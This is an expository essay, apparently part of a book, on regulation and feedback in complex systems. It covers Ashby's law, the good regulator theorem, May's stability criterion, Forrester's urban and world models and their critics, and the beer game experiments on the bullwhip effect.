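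The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the figure of a million bits per division. Two manoeuvres count as different disturbances only if the same order from the general would lead to different outcomes, and most of what a division does in a day may make no difference to the battle. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) describes the law as a restatement of Shannon's tenth theorem, on correcting noise in a message. It adds that how disturbances are counted is the key assumption in any real application.

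*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes the related criticism that Ashby's law ignores scale. Raindrops hit a surface in countless patterns, but the surface doesn't need a separate response to each one because the drops affect it only at a small scale. A regulator that can respond on a large scale can work from a coarse description of its surroundings, so the general might need to know only which way each division is heading.

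Explaining a failure afterwards by saying that the regulator lacked requisite variety only repeats that it failed. The law of requisite variety has practical content if an investigator first lists the disturbances that need different responses and then counts the responses that the staff could have selected correctly. If there are fewer responses than disturbances, some failures were certain, however competent and well-meaning the staff.

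### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby's paper is best known for its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." If that is true, a wrong or missing model would explain many regulators' failures.

The proof assumes a system whose states occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator responds to each state, and its response may be partly random. The state and the response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

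An optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state of the system. If it sometimes produced outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state, shifting a little probability towards whichever is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven. That always lowers the entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. Several responses may still lead to the same outcome. The simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them in each state, so its response is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

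The paper concedes that other optimal regulators may not be models, and calls them unnecessarily complex. A caretaker who tosses a coin each morning to choose between two identical heaters gets the same water temperatures as one who always uses the left-hand heater. By the paper's definition, only the second caretaker is a model of the water supply.

The theorem also uses the word "model" in a very weak sense. According to the abstract, the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that their states correspond one to one. But the theorem requires only a function, which can map several states to one. In the shower table, the rule with the lowest entropy uses the same setting for a shortfall of 2 degrees as for one of 8. If one setting were best in every condition, the simplest optimal regulator would never change its setting, and it would still count as a model. Conant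 and Ashby wrote that one could seemingly make any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions, but they thought their own case was still worth stating.

The definition of success is narrow as well. By this definition, the rule that turns the heater off as the water gets colder is optimal, because it produces the fewest and most regular outcomes. The paper mentions two other criteria, staying within an acceptable set and keeping the average squared deviation small. It uses entropy instead because entropy also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

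The mathematician John Baez pointed out in a 2016 blog post that the good regulator theorem proves less than its title states. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. People who make a model usually try to reconstruct the variables inside a system, but the proof does not require a regulator to do that.

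The stronger reading is still in use despite these objections. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, use it as a basis for thinking about the compressed internal pictures of the world that some AI systems learn. A good model is often useful, as it is for the predictive regulators that compensate for delay, but the 1970 proof doesn't show that one is necessary.

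### A repaired theorem

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefine what it means to have a model, which lets them prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator.

The thermostat has two internal states, on and off. Each minute the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20 and "warm" at 21 or above. The thermostat switches on if the reading is "cold", switches off if it is "warm" and stays as it is if it is "middle".

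Virgo and colleagues describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's state determines its action, and its sensor reading determines its next state. The environment's state and the agent's action together determine the environment's next state and the sensor reading. The two machines form a single system whose state is a pair of the agent's state and the environment's state, such as (on, 19).

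An observer chooses which pairs are acceptable, such as all those with a room temperature from 19 to 21. Some acceptable pairs lead out of this set. From (off, 19), for example, the room cools to 18. The agent counts as a good regulator if the acceptable set contains at least one group of pairs that the system never leaves once it has entered. Virgo and colleagues call such a group a *regulating set*. Here it is the cycle (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21), (off, 20) and back to (on, 19).

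The regulating set determines which beliefs the observer attributes to the thermostat. It pairs "on" with 19 and 20, so the observer interprets a thermostat that is on as believing that the room is at 19 or 20, and one that is off as believing that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it for a minute expects it to be at 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads "warm", the room must be at 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, 20 or 21, includes the actual temperature. This belief is less precise than it could be, but the definition allows an agent to forget.

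According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs about its environment that update consistently and always imply that its goal is met. The proof does not require the regulator to be simple or to see the whole environment. It does assume that the regulator and its environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that the extension to random systems is not obvious.

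The model may be trivial, as it is for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute to it only one belief, that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. This belief is true and never changes, and the doorstop does not use it. The theorem also covers a detective who searches for clues and eliminates suspects, but the beliefs an observer would attribute to the detective change with every witness. Researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model, and Virgo and colleagues place such systems between the doorstop and the detective.

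They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers of regulators should always start by building a model. The attributed beliefs also depend on the observer, who chooses the agent's boundary, the acceptable set and the regulating set, much as Beer's observer imputes a purpose. An investigator can't use either theorem to show that a failed system lacked a model. It is more useful to find out which changes in the environment required a different response but left the regulator's internal state the same, which is again a question of effective variety.

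### Too many connections

An organisation that lacks variety can hire specialists, add sensors and write new rules, then connect them all so they can coordinate. In 1970 Ashby and Mark Gardner used a computer to study randomly connected systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. As they increased the *connectance* C, the probability that one part directly affects another, the systems tended to stay stable up to a critical level and then suddenly become unstable.

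May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, worked out the limit for large systems. He was an ecologist, and his parts were species, but the calculation applies to any S parts with small deviations x₁, x₂ and so on. Left alone, each deviation dies away at a rate of 1. The parts also push on one another, so that

rate of change of xᵢ = −xᵢ + the sum of aᵢⱼ·xⱼ over the other parts j

As Allesina Lab, an ecology research group, describes the set-up, each effect aᵢⱼ between two interacting species comes at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For large S, the system is almost certain to be stable if

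σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is above 1.

The square root can be explained with a rough argument. Each part receives about SC effects from the others. Because these effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and their total grows only with the square root of their number, to about σ√(SC). If this total is less than 1, each part's own correction is stronger than the combined effect of the others, and deviations shrink. Otherwise, some pattern of deviations reinforces itself and grows.

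With 100 parts and a connectance of 0.1, each part receives about ten effects, and σ must be below 1/√10, or 0.32, for the system to be stable. With 400 parts and the same connectance, each part receives about forty effects, and the limit falls to 0.16. A system with σ = 0.25 would become unstable on reaching 160 parts, even if no existing part changed and no connection became stronger. Reducing the connectance of the 400-part system to 0.025 would keep the number of effects per part at about ten and the limit at 0.32.

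The figure of 1 is the strength of each part's self-correction. Jacquet and colleagues (2016) state the criterion generally as σ√(SC) < d, where d is the average strength of competition among members of the same species. If each part corrects itself twice as strongly, the system can remain stable with connections twice as strong. A long enough delay in this self-correction would lower the limit again.

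As with a single loop, an unstable system need not collapse, and may instead cycle or settle in a different state.

### Real networks are not random

Tropical forests and coral reefs have many species with complex interactions, and they persist. Their interactions may be weaker or sparser than those in a random model, and ecologists have found that connectance falls as the number of species rises. The pattern of these interactions may also matter.

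In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2012) found that predator–prey interactions are stabilising, while competition and mutualism (in which two species help each other) are destabilising. The sign rule for feedback loops suggests why. More prey means more predators (plus) and more predators means fewer prey (minus), so each pair forms a negative feedback loop. Two species that help each other form a positive loop, and so do two competitors, because the product of two minuses is a plus.

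If every interacting pair consists of a predator and its prey, with strengths from the same normal distribution, the limit on σ is higher than in May's random system by a factor of π/(π−2), or about 2.75. For 100 species at a connectance of 0.1, this raises the limit from 0.32 to 0.87. If all the interactions are mutualistic, the roughly ten effects on each species, with an average size of 0.8σ, add up to 8σ instead of partly cancelling, so σ has to be below about 0.12. Increasing the number of species to 400 at the same connectance cuts this limit to a quarter, about 0.03, whereas in May's random system it only halves the limit.

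Allesina and Tang also proved that a predator–prey network can be stable at any size if the pairs are tightly coupled. In the extreme case, where the two effects in each pair are exactly equal and opposite, the interactions can move a disturbance around but can't enlarge it overall. But imposing a realistic food-web structure on a predator–prey network made stability less likely, and so did a large share of weak interactions. The fact that real networks are not random therefore doesn't mean that complex systems are generally stable. Predicting stability requires knowing the signs of the interactions and how they pair up, as well as S, C and σ.

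Chadwick (1977), in *The Limits of the Plannable*, argued that the work of Gardner, Ashby and May must also apply to attempts to plan the future of societies and economies. His argument is an analogy, because hardly anyone knows how strongly each part of a society or economy acts on the others, or in which direction. Those measurements would be needed to tell whether a given plan was near the threshold.

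### Loosely connected groups

Chadwick also reported Ashby's view that systems stay reliable over long periods because their parts are not fully joined. The economist Herbert Simon had developed a more specific version of this idea in 1962. He argued that many complex systems are *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they consist of groups whose members interact strongly with one another but only weakly with other groups. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run, but over the long run the groups affect one another, mostly through their overall condition rather than their internal details.

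Suppose a firm has 400 units, each of which receives effects from forty others, with random signs and a typical strength of 0.2. May's quantity is 0.2 × √40, or about 1.26, which is above 1, so the firm is unstable. Now suppose the firm is split into ten divisions of forty units. Each unit still receives forty effects, but ten come from its own division at a strength of 0.2 and thirty come from other divisions at 0.05. The squares of these strengths add up to 0.475, and the square root of that is about 0.69, well below 1.

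In this calculation, the firm becomes stable because most of its links are weaker. Thirty weak links scattered at random would lower May's quantity by as much. The grouping helps by slowing the spread of trouble. If every unit in one division deviates by a similar amount, with random signs, a unit in the same division receives a push of about 63 per cent of that amount, and a unit elsewhere about 9 per cent. The other divisions have time to notice and respond, and a manager can study one division without understanding the whole firm.

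Weak links between divisions also have a drawback under Ashby's law. When two divisions must respond to a disturbance together, each has to learn what the other knows, but links that limit the spread of trouble may also limit the flow of information. A firm that separates its divisions to contain ordinary failures may therefore lack the effective variety to deal with a shock that hits several of them at once.

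## Computer simulations of firms, cities and policies

Forrester asked people how they made their decisions, wrote their answers as rules, and used a computer to calculate the rules' combined effects. He therefore did not need the measurements that May's criterion would require for a firm or a city.

### Building and running a model

Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, reported that staff at General Electric and many other companies mostly understood their immediate surroundings and could give sensible reasons for what they did. But he found that their combined policies were often sufficient to cause a falling market share or unstable employment.

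A system dynamics model starts with a list of stocks. Forrester built his world model in 1970 for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. It has five stocks: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to farming. Stocks change only through their flows, so the modeller writes a rule that calculates each flow from the current stocks. In the world model, the death rate is a normal rate adjusted by multipliers for pollution, food and other conditions. When pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level, its multiplier is 2, which would raise a normal death rate of 2 per cent a year to 4 per cent. At 60 times the 1970 level, the multiplier is 10 and the death rate would be 20 per cent.

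The computer starts from an initial value for each stock. It calculates all the flows, uses them to update the stocks over a short interval, and repeats the calculation with the new values. Nobody has to solve the equations, so the rules can have any degree of nonlinearity, unlike those in most of the stability theorems. The modeller compares the run with the system's known history, then changes a rule to represent a policy and runs the model again.

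Forrester did not estimate his rules statistically from past records. He thought people usually had enough information but went wrong in working out its consequences. When he refined a model until one person agreed with every assumption, the model usually behaved in a way that person had not expected.

In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows (2009) uses a Slinky, a loose toy spring, to illustrate the role of structure. When she holds it from above and takes away the hand supporting it from below, it bounces, whereas the box it came in hangs still when held the same way.

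### Forrester's three claims

Forrester drew three general claims about social systems from his models of firms and cities. Most policies that people choose have little effect, because they act on a symptom and the rest of the system compensates. A few points in the system have a strong influence, but people who rely on intuition tend to change them in the wrong direction. A policy that improves matters for five to ten years usually makes them worse after that, while one that helps in the long run may do harm at first.

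He blamed the habits people learn from simple systems. Someone who touches a hot stove is burned immediately and at the point of contact, so the cause is obvious. In a city, the cause of a problem may lie decades in the past and in another part of the system. Something closer to the problem that rises and falls with it can look like the cause.

The theorems on feedback and delay allow all three patterns, but Forrester based his use of "most" and "usually" on a few models, the best known of which is his model of a city.

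### Subsidised housing in *Urban Dynamics*

Forrester's city model grew out of his conversations with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1968. It has nine main stocks, three each of businesses, housing and people. According to the Harvard Crimson (1971), premium housing in the model lasts about 30 years before it becomes workers' housing. After about another 50 years it passes to the "underemployed", Forrester's word for people without steady or skilled work. A full run covers 250 years.

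If a government pays for low-cost housing in a city that already has too few jobs for its poorer residents, the housing attracts more poor people from elsewhere. They compete for the same jobs, living standards fall, and the extra inflow stops once the city is no more attractive than other places. This negative feedback cancels the benefit of the housing. Bartelet explains in *Slum dynamics* that the model calculates the city's attractiveness by multiplying five factors. If the housing factor rises by a quarter, attractiveness returns to its old level only when the product of the other four has fallen by a fifth.

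The new buildings also take up land that businesses could have used, so jobs become scarcer as more people look for them. Forrester added a positive feedback loop in which a poorer area creates political pressure for still more low-cost housing.

Forrester simulated job programmes, training, federal aid and low-cost housing, and concluded that they ranged from useless to harmful, even for the city's poorer residents. The Harvard Crimson reported that federal aid helped more of the underemployed move into better work, but newcomers cancelled the gain. After fifty simulated years, the city had 8 per cent more underemployed people, and the number of them per available job was 9 per cent higher. Low-cost housing did the most damage. Forrester proposed removing 5 per cent of the poorest housing each year and giving the land to industry.

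Forrester recalled in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved* that audiences of city officials and Black residents took three to five hours to accept this argument and grew angrier until they did. They had some reason to object. The model treats the country around the city as unchanging, so it leaves out poor people who would have moved to the city but have to live elsewhere because they find no housing. A city could therefore improve its figures through clearance without reducing poverty. Forrester held that no class of people can stay much better or worse off in one city than in the rest of the country. He expected clearance to help existing residents into better jobs without driving them out, but a one-city model can't show whether the country as a whole would gain.

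The Harvard Crimson also pointed out that the model left out suburbs. When other modellers added the rest of the nation's cities, and then the suburbs, they got very different results for the same kinds of programme. Jarzynka and Richardson (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*, challenged the model from within system dynamics by building an alternative and testing actual American housing policies on both. Forrester's housing stock includes empty and unliveable buildings, which exaggerates the supply and draws newcomers in too quickly. His result depends on how strongly spare housing attracts people, which he set by judgement.

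### Policy resistance

Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, uses the term *policy resistance* for cases in which an intervention fails because of the system's response to it. A new policy disturbs the feedback loops that already hold the system in its current state. If those loops have a combined gain G of 4, only a fifth of the intended change remains, because their sensitivity is 1/(1+G). A loop whose corrections accumulate eventually cancels the entire change.

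Once such a loop has settled, the variable it regulates is no worse than before, so a policy can backfire only if the response also affects something else. One of Sterman's examples is the low-tar, low-nicotine cigarette, whose smokers compensate by smoking more and inhaling for longer. If a new cigarette delivers half the nicotine and two-thirds of the tar, a smoker who keeps his nicotine intake steady by smoking twice as many takes in a third more tar than before.

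Sterman also lists fire suppression, which lets dead wood build up until it feeds larger fires, and levees, which encourage people to build on flood plains. Other items on his list are weaker examples of policy resistance. The United States spends more on health care than any other country and lags behind most developed nations in life expectancy, but this doesn't show that a feedback loop defeated any particular policy. To show policy resistance, an investigator has to find the response and show that the policy provoked it.

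### Fixes that fail, shifted burdens and eroding goals

Meadows and other system dynamicists have described structures that recur in very different organisations. In *fixes that fail*, a remedy removes a symptom now and brings some of it back later. Suppose a factory clears its late orders every month by working overtime, and its tired staff make mistakes that delay other orders the next month. If 10 orders a month run late for unrelated reasons, and each late order cleared by overtime causes r new ones, then

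late orders next month = 10 + r × late orders this month

The number settles at 20 a month when r is 0.5 and at 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, it never stops rising. The manager sees overtime clear every late order each month, so overtime always appears to work.

In *shifting the burden*, two negative loops act on the same symptom, and the quick one removes the signal that would have started the slow one. A company might call in consultants whenever a machine breaks down. The machine runs again, so nobody feels an urgent need to train the company's own mechanics. Their skills fade until the next breakdown does require consultants. Unlike the late orders, this symptom can stay under control for years. The company discovers its dependence when the consultants leave or double their fees. Meadows compares this structure to addiction.

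*Eroding goals*, which she calls drift to low performance, occurs when people close part of a gap by lowering the goal. Take a railway that scores its service in points and starts at its goal of 100. Ageing equipment costs it 1 point a month. Managers correct the gap between goal and performance at a rate that would close it over 4 months, so each month they recover a quarter of it. Performance therefore changes by

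gap/4 − 1

points a month. If the goal is fixed, this reaches zero when the gap is 4, and performance settles at 96.

Now suppose the managers also move the goal towards actual performance over 12 months, so that it falls by a twelfth of the gap each month. The gap then changes by

1 − gap/4 − gap/12 = 1 − gap/3

and settles at 3. With a gap of 3, corrections recover 0.75 points a month while ageing equipment still takes away 1, so performance falls by 0.25. The goal falls by 3/12, which is also 0.25. Rounded to whole points, the two railways compare as follows.

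| Month | Performance with fixed goal | Gap with fixed goal | Drifting goal | Performance with drifting goal | Gap with drifting goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 96 | 4 | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| 24 | 96 | 4 | 95 | 92 | 3 |
| 60 | 96 | 4 | 86 | 83 | 3 |
| 120 | 96 | 4 | 71 | 68 | 3 |

A director who judges managers by how close they come to their goals will prefer the railway with the drifting goal in every year. That railway's decline is also hard to undo. If the company replaces all the equipment after five years and the pressure ends, the railway with the fixed goal returns to 100, but at the other one, goal and performance meet at 85 and stay there.

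### Leverage points

If managers halve the time they take to close a gap, or let the goal drift half as fast, the decline slows to about 0.14 points a month but doesn't stop. If they instead give an outside standard of 100 half the weight each time they revise the goal, the decline stops with the goal at 96 and performance at 92.

This fits Meadows's ranking of twelve places to intervene in a system. Near the bottom she put numbers, such as taxes and subsidies, and the sizes of stocks. Delays and the strength of feedback loops come higher, followed by who gets what information, the rules, the goals of the system and finally the beliefs behind those goals. Tying the railway's goal to an outside standard adds a connection and achieves more than adjusting either rate.

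Meadows's ranking summarises her experience as a modeller, and it has exceptions. She accepted that changing a number can matter a great deal when it pushes a loop past a threshold. For the bather with one step of delay, for example, cutting the gain from 1.2 to 0.8 turns growing swings into swings that die away. People therefore need to understand the loop before using the list, which can't replace a model of it.

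### Nordhaus on *World Dynamics*

Forrester published his world model in *World Dynamics* in 1971. In its basic run, quality of life peaks in the 1950s, and by 2020 it has fallen far enough to stop population growth. If the world cuts its use of resources by 75 per cent after 1970, growth continues until pollution causes a collapse, and within 20 years the population falls to a sixth of its 2030 peak. In a related run, halving the pollution from each unit of industry delays the collapse by 20 years, and the population grows 25 per cent larger first. Forrester found a stable run with a high quality of life, but it required several changes at once, including less investment and less emphasis on food production.

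Nordhaus (1973), in *World dynamics*, called Forrester's model measurement without data. He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships and wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." The chemist Ugo Bardi quotes this sentence in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), a defence of Forrester.

Nordhaus, then an economist at Yale, gave his reasons more plainly in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974). Forrester assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, while almost every study had found the opposite. When Nordhaus changed that assumption in a simplified version of the model, people became richer than they had ever been. Forrester also left out invention. Over the previous century, the output from a given amount of labour, capital and land had grown by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year.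 At that rate, it would grow 4- to 19-fold over another century. When resources run out in the model, prices don't rise, firms don't recycle and governments do nothing. Nordhaus added that nobody could understand a model with so many nonlinear relationships. He preferred models of one or two equations fitted to data.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had misread the population equation by taking the relationship between the birth rate and the material standard of living, with all other factors held constant, and comparing it with historical data in which those factors were changing. When they ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as in the data. Forrester had also adjusted the model so that it started from estimates for 1900 and passed through the conditions of 1970.

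The reply answers the objection about population as Nordhaus had stated it. But a model can match the overall data even if some of its individual relationships are wrong, and conditions at two dates do little to constrain 22 relationships. Nordhaus (1992) later accepted that *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the follow-up study by Meadows and her colleagues, had made some attempt to calibrate its equations, but none to estimate them statistically.

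His point about invention is harder to answer. Forrester included better technology, but only as a single step in 1970. Halving the pollution per unit of output once offsets one doubling of output, which takes 20 years at 3.5 per cent growth. If pollution per unit instead fell as fast as output grew, total pollution would hold steady for as long as the improvement continued, which could prevent the collapse instead of postponing it.

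The world's population was still growing in 2020, contrary to the basic run. In *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), Ed Bradon adds that world output is about five times its 1970 level after inflation, and that the death rate from air pollution almost halved between 1990 and 2021. He goes too far in saying that all this was impossible in the model, because in the run with lower resource use, capital and population keep growing until the pollution crisis.

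A former student of Forrester's commented under Works in Progress' excerpt from the essay that Forrester had never claimed the forecasts were correct, and that the models exist to help people understand nonlinear systems. That is a fair defence of the model as a teaching tool, but Forrester also used it to argue for slower industrialisation, which requires it to be roughly right about the world. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the model's value as a policy tool.

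### Large models or simple working systems

The planner Douglass Lee made a broader case in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), which covered both *Urban Dynamics* and the land-use models that American planners had built in the 1960s. He listed seven sins of such models. They were designed to reproduce too much at once, and their results were too coarse for decisions about a particular neighbourhood. They needed enormous amounts of data. Their equations often didn't behave as their builders claimed, and errors in different parts compounded in ways that nobody could trace. The computing methods introduced further errors, and the models cost too much. Lee advised planners to begin with a specific problem and build only very simple models.

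The complaints about data and cost hardly apply to Forrester's models, which used little historical data and ran in minutes. He answered the other complaints with a general argument that nobody can avoid using a model. Legislators who reject a computer model still act on a mental one, which is vague and changes during a conversation, and its assumptions are hidden.

This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but written assumptions can still be false. Using a computer can also lead people to trust them more than they should. Nordhaus complained to Oltmans that people would ignore a man who announced that everyone would be dead in a hundred years, yet listened when the same claim came from a computer.

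Bradon accepts that Forrester succeeded at General Electric, where he based production on longer-term sales instead of the latest orders and sped up the flow of information. But Bradon thinks a four-stage supply chain under a single management is about as much as anyone can analyse this way. In a whole society, people have their own plans and organise against changes they dislike. Bradon prefers the advice of John Gall, a Michigan paediatrician whose humorous book *Systemantics* (1975) claims that every complex system that works grew out of a simple one that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works.

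Bradon's examples include the electric grid, which began in 1881 with a few lamps and a water wheel in Godalming, England. Estonia introduced electronic identity cards for signing documents and filing taxes, then gradually added voting, prescriptions and other services. In the 1950s General Bernard Schriever charted the committees that oversaw America's missile programme and persuaded his superior to bypass rather than reform them.

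These examples are successes picked out afterwards, with no count of the simple systems that worked but then failed to grow. The missile programme also fits Gall's rule badly. By Bradon's own account, it cost over $100 billion in today's money, and its engineers had to work out engines, targeting and warheads more or less from scratch. Growing from a working system also offers less protection than Gall suggests, because in May's random networks a stable system can become unstable just by adding more parts of the same kind.

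System dynamicists offer simulation as an alternative to trial and error. Sterman compares their models to flight simulators, in which managers can learn from mistakes without causing harm. Where a small trial gives a quick and clear result, as with Estonia's tax returns, Gall's advice seems better, because a real trial includes whatever a modeller would have left out. His advice helps much less with a levee or a fishery, where a policy may look successful for decades. By the time it fails, people may have built on the flood plain or the fish may be gone.

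### Sufficient structures and actual causes

Forrester showed that a company's policies could produce its troubles on their own, but the troubles may still have had another cause. The same difficulty affects world models. Keyfitz (1977), in *Understanding World Models*, found that their results ranged from economic collapse and mass starvation to prosperity for two or three times the population at the time.

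A model can match the record perfectly and still give the wrong explanation. Suppose two railways are each performing 3 points below their goal. The first has the drifting goal from the earlier calculation and a constant pressure of 1 point a month. The second has a fixed goal, but the pressure on it starts at 1 point a month and rises by a sixteenth of a point every month. Managers at both recover a quarter of the gap each month. Performance then falls by 0.25 points a month at both railways, so a model of eroding goals fits the second railway's performance perfectly even though its goal never changes.

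An investigator who also looks up the goals can tell the two railways apart. After two years, the gap is still 3 points at the first railway but has grown to 9 at the second. Holding the goal constant would stop the decline at the first railway, but the second has had a constant goal all along and needs new equipment.

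## Laboratory experiments on delayed feedback, with people and with AI agents

The two railways had matching records but different faults. Laboratory experimenters avoid this problem by building the system themselves. They know every loop and delay in it, so they can watch how people control it and then change one thing at a time.

### The beer game

The best-known experiment of this kind is the beer game, which began at MIT around 1960 as an exercise for management students. A team of four players takes the roles of retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Pennies on a board stand for cases of beer. Each week, every player receives beer from the supplier above, ships what the customer below has ordered, and decides how much to order. An order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two weeks to arrive, so a player waits at least three weeks, and longer if the supplier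 has run out. The factory can brew any amount, but it also waits three weeks.

Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar a week. Every player pays a dollar into a kitty, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost. The players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

At the start, every player has 12 cases in stock, and 4 cases a week move through the chain. The only change from outside the chain comes in week 5, when customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the game ends.

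For *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected the records of 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players kept the records by hand, and he discarded every game with more than minor bookkeeping errors. This left 11 games with 44 players, who were MIT students and business executives. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining games somewhat understate how badly people play. The table gives averages over the 11 games.

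| Role | Highest weekly order (cases) | Week of highest order | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 | $380 | $54 |

The average team spent $2,028, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The benchmark is the lowest cost a computer achieved using a simple ordering rule and the same limited information as the players. A more sophisticated rule might achieve a lower cost.

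The public raised its weekly orders by 4 cases, and the factory's weekly orders rose by 28 at their peak. This increase in the size of swings as orders pass up a supply chain is called the *bullwhip effect*. The chain also oscillated, with an average period of 21 weeks, although demand had changed only once.

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customers had bought each week. Most drew a wave that climbed to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some refused to believe them. They had blamed customers for swings that their own team had produced. When Sterman asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand.

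### How ignoring the supply line produces the swings

Sterman fitted one rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × supply line)

If the formula gives a negative number, the player orders nothing. Expected demand is a running estimate based on recent orders, and a backlog counts as negative stock. The gain α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts a case on order as much as a case on the shelf, while a player with a β of 0 ignores orders until they arrive.

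On average, the rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a player's orders. The average α was 0.26 and the average β was 0.34, compared with 1 for both in the benchmark. The average β means that players counted about a third of the beer they had on order. Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds.

The example of a single player whose supplier always delivers in three weeks shows the effect of β alone. Demand jumps from 4 to 8 cases in week 1, and he knows it will stay there. He wants 12 cases in stock and closes 65 per cent of the gap each week, rounded to whole cases. The table shows the results if he ignores the beer on order (β = 0) and if he counts all of it (β = 1). In the second case his target is 28 cases, with 12 in stock and 16 on order.

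| Week | Order, ignoring the supply line | Stock | Order, counting the supply line | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 0 | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| 11 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 13 | 16 | −1 | 8 | 12 |
| 18 | 0 | 26 | 8 | 12 |

The forgetful player sees his stock falling for three weeks and orders more each week, because nothing he has ordered has arrived yet. When the beer arrives, he has far too much, stops ordering and eventually runs short again. The cycle repeats about every ten weeks, even though he forecasts demand perfectly. The other player orders the 12 extra cases he needs to make up for the delay, then goes back to 8 a week.

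The second player's first order is still 16 cases, four times his usual order. After a lasting rise in demand, anyone who wants to restore his stock to its old level must order more than he sells for a time. Some amplification in Sterman's game was therefore reasonable, and a supplier who sees only the order of 16 can't tell whether it is a one-off.

With a three-week wait, swings die away if α is below about 0.62, even if the player ignores the supply line completely. The average player's α was 0.26, well below this limit. But suppliers in the game ran out of beer, which made the wait longer, and with a six-week wait the limit falls to about 0.28. Each player also had to deal with swings in the orders coming from further down the supply chain.

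The factory player on a team called Grizzly had the same settings as the forgetful player, closing 65% of the gap each week (α = 0.65) and ignoring the supply line (β = 0). When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory's orders rose to 50, and the factory later held 69 surplus cases. On another team, Suds, the distributor's orders reached 50. The factory player there counted the whole supply line and closed about a third of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

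A low β doesn't prove that players forgot their orders, because someone who expects the other three players to behave erratically might order extra as insurance, and the fitted rule could make this look like forgetting. An earlier experiment by Sterman makes forgetting more plausible. Each person managed investment in a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. People still failed to allow for investments they had started but not completed, and the economy went through large cycles.

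### When everyone knows the demand

Players in Sterman's game didn't know what customers would do, so ordering more when demand seemed to be rising could have been rational. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ruled out this explanation. They told everyone that demand each week was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8, and left the statement on the board throughout the game. A computer kept the records. Because players knew the range and odds of demand, they didn't need to forecast it from recent orders. The game also removed the other three usual commercial reasons for the bullwhip effect. Prices never changed, so players had no reason to buy ahead of price rises. They could order any amount without a set-up cost, so they had no reason to order in batches. Each supplier had only one customer, so players had no reason to exaggerate orders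 to get a bigger share of scarce goods.

In this game a sensible player can keep the total of his stock and supply line constant. Each week the total falls by what he sells, so he orders exactly that amount. If every player does this, each passes on the orders he receives unchanged, and there is no bullwhip effect.

The 44 business students played in 11 teams over 48 simulated weeks and still produced the bullwhip effect. They again gave too little weight to the supply line, although each player could earn up to $20 more if the team kept its costs down. Croson and Donohue also ran a less formal version with 20 members of a professional logistics association, some of whom already knew the game, and got results consistent with the students'.

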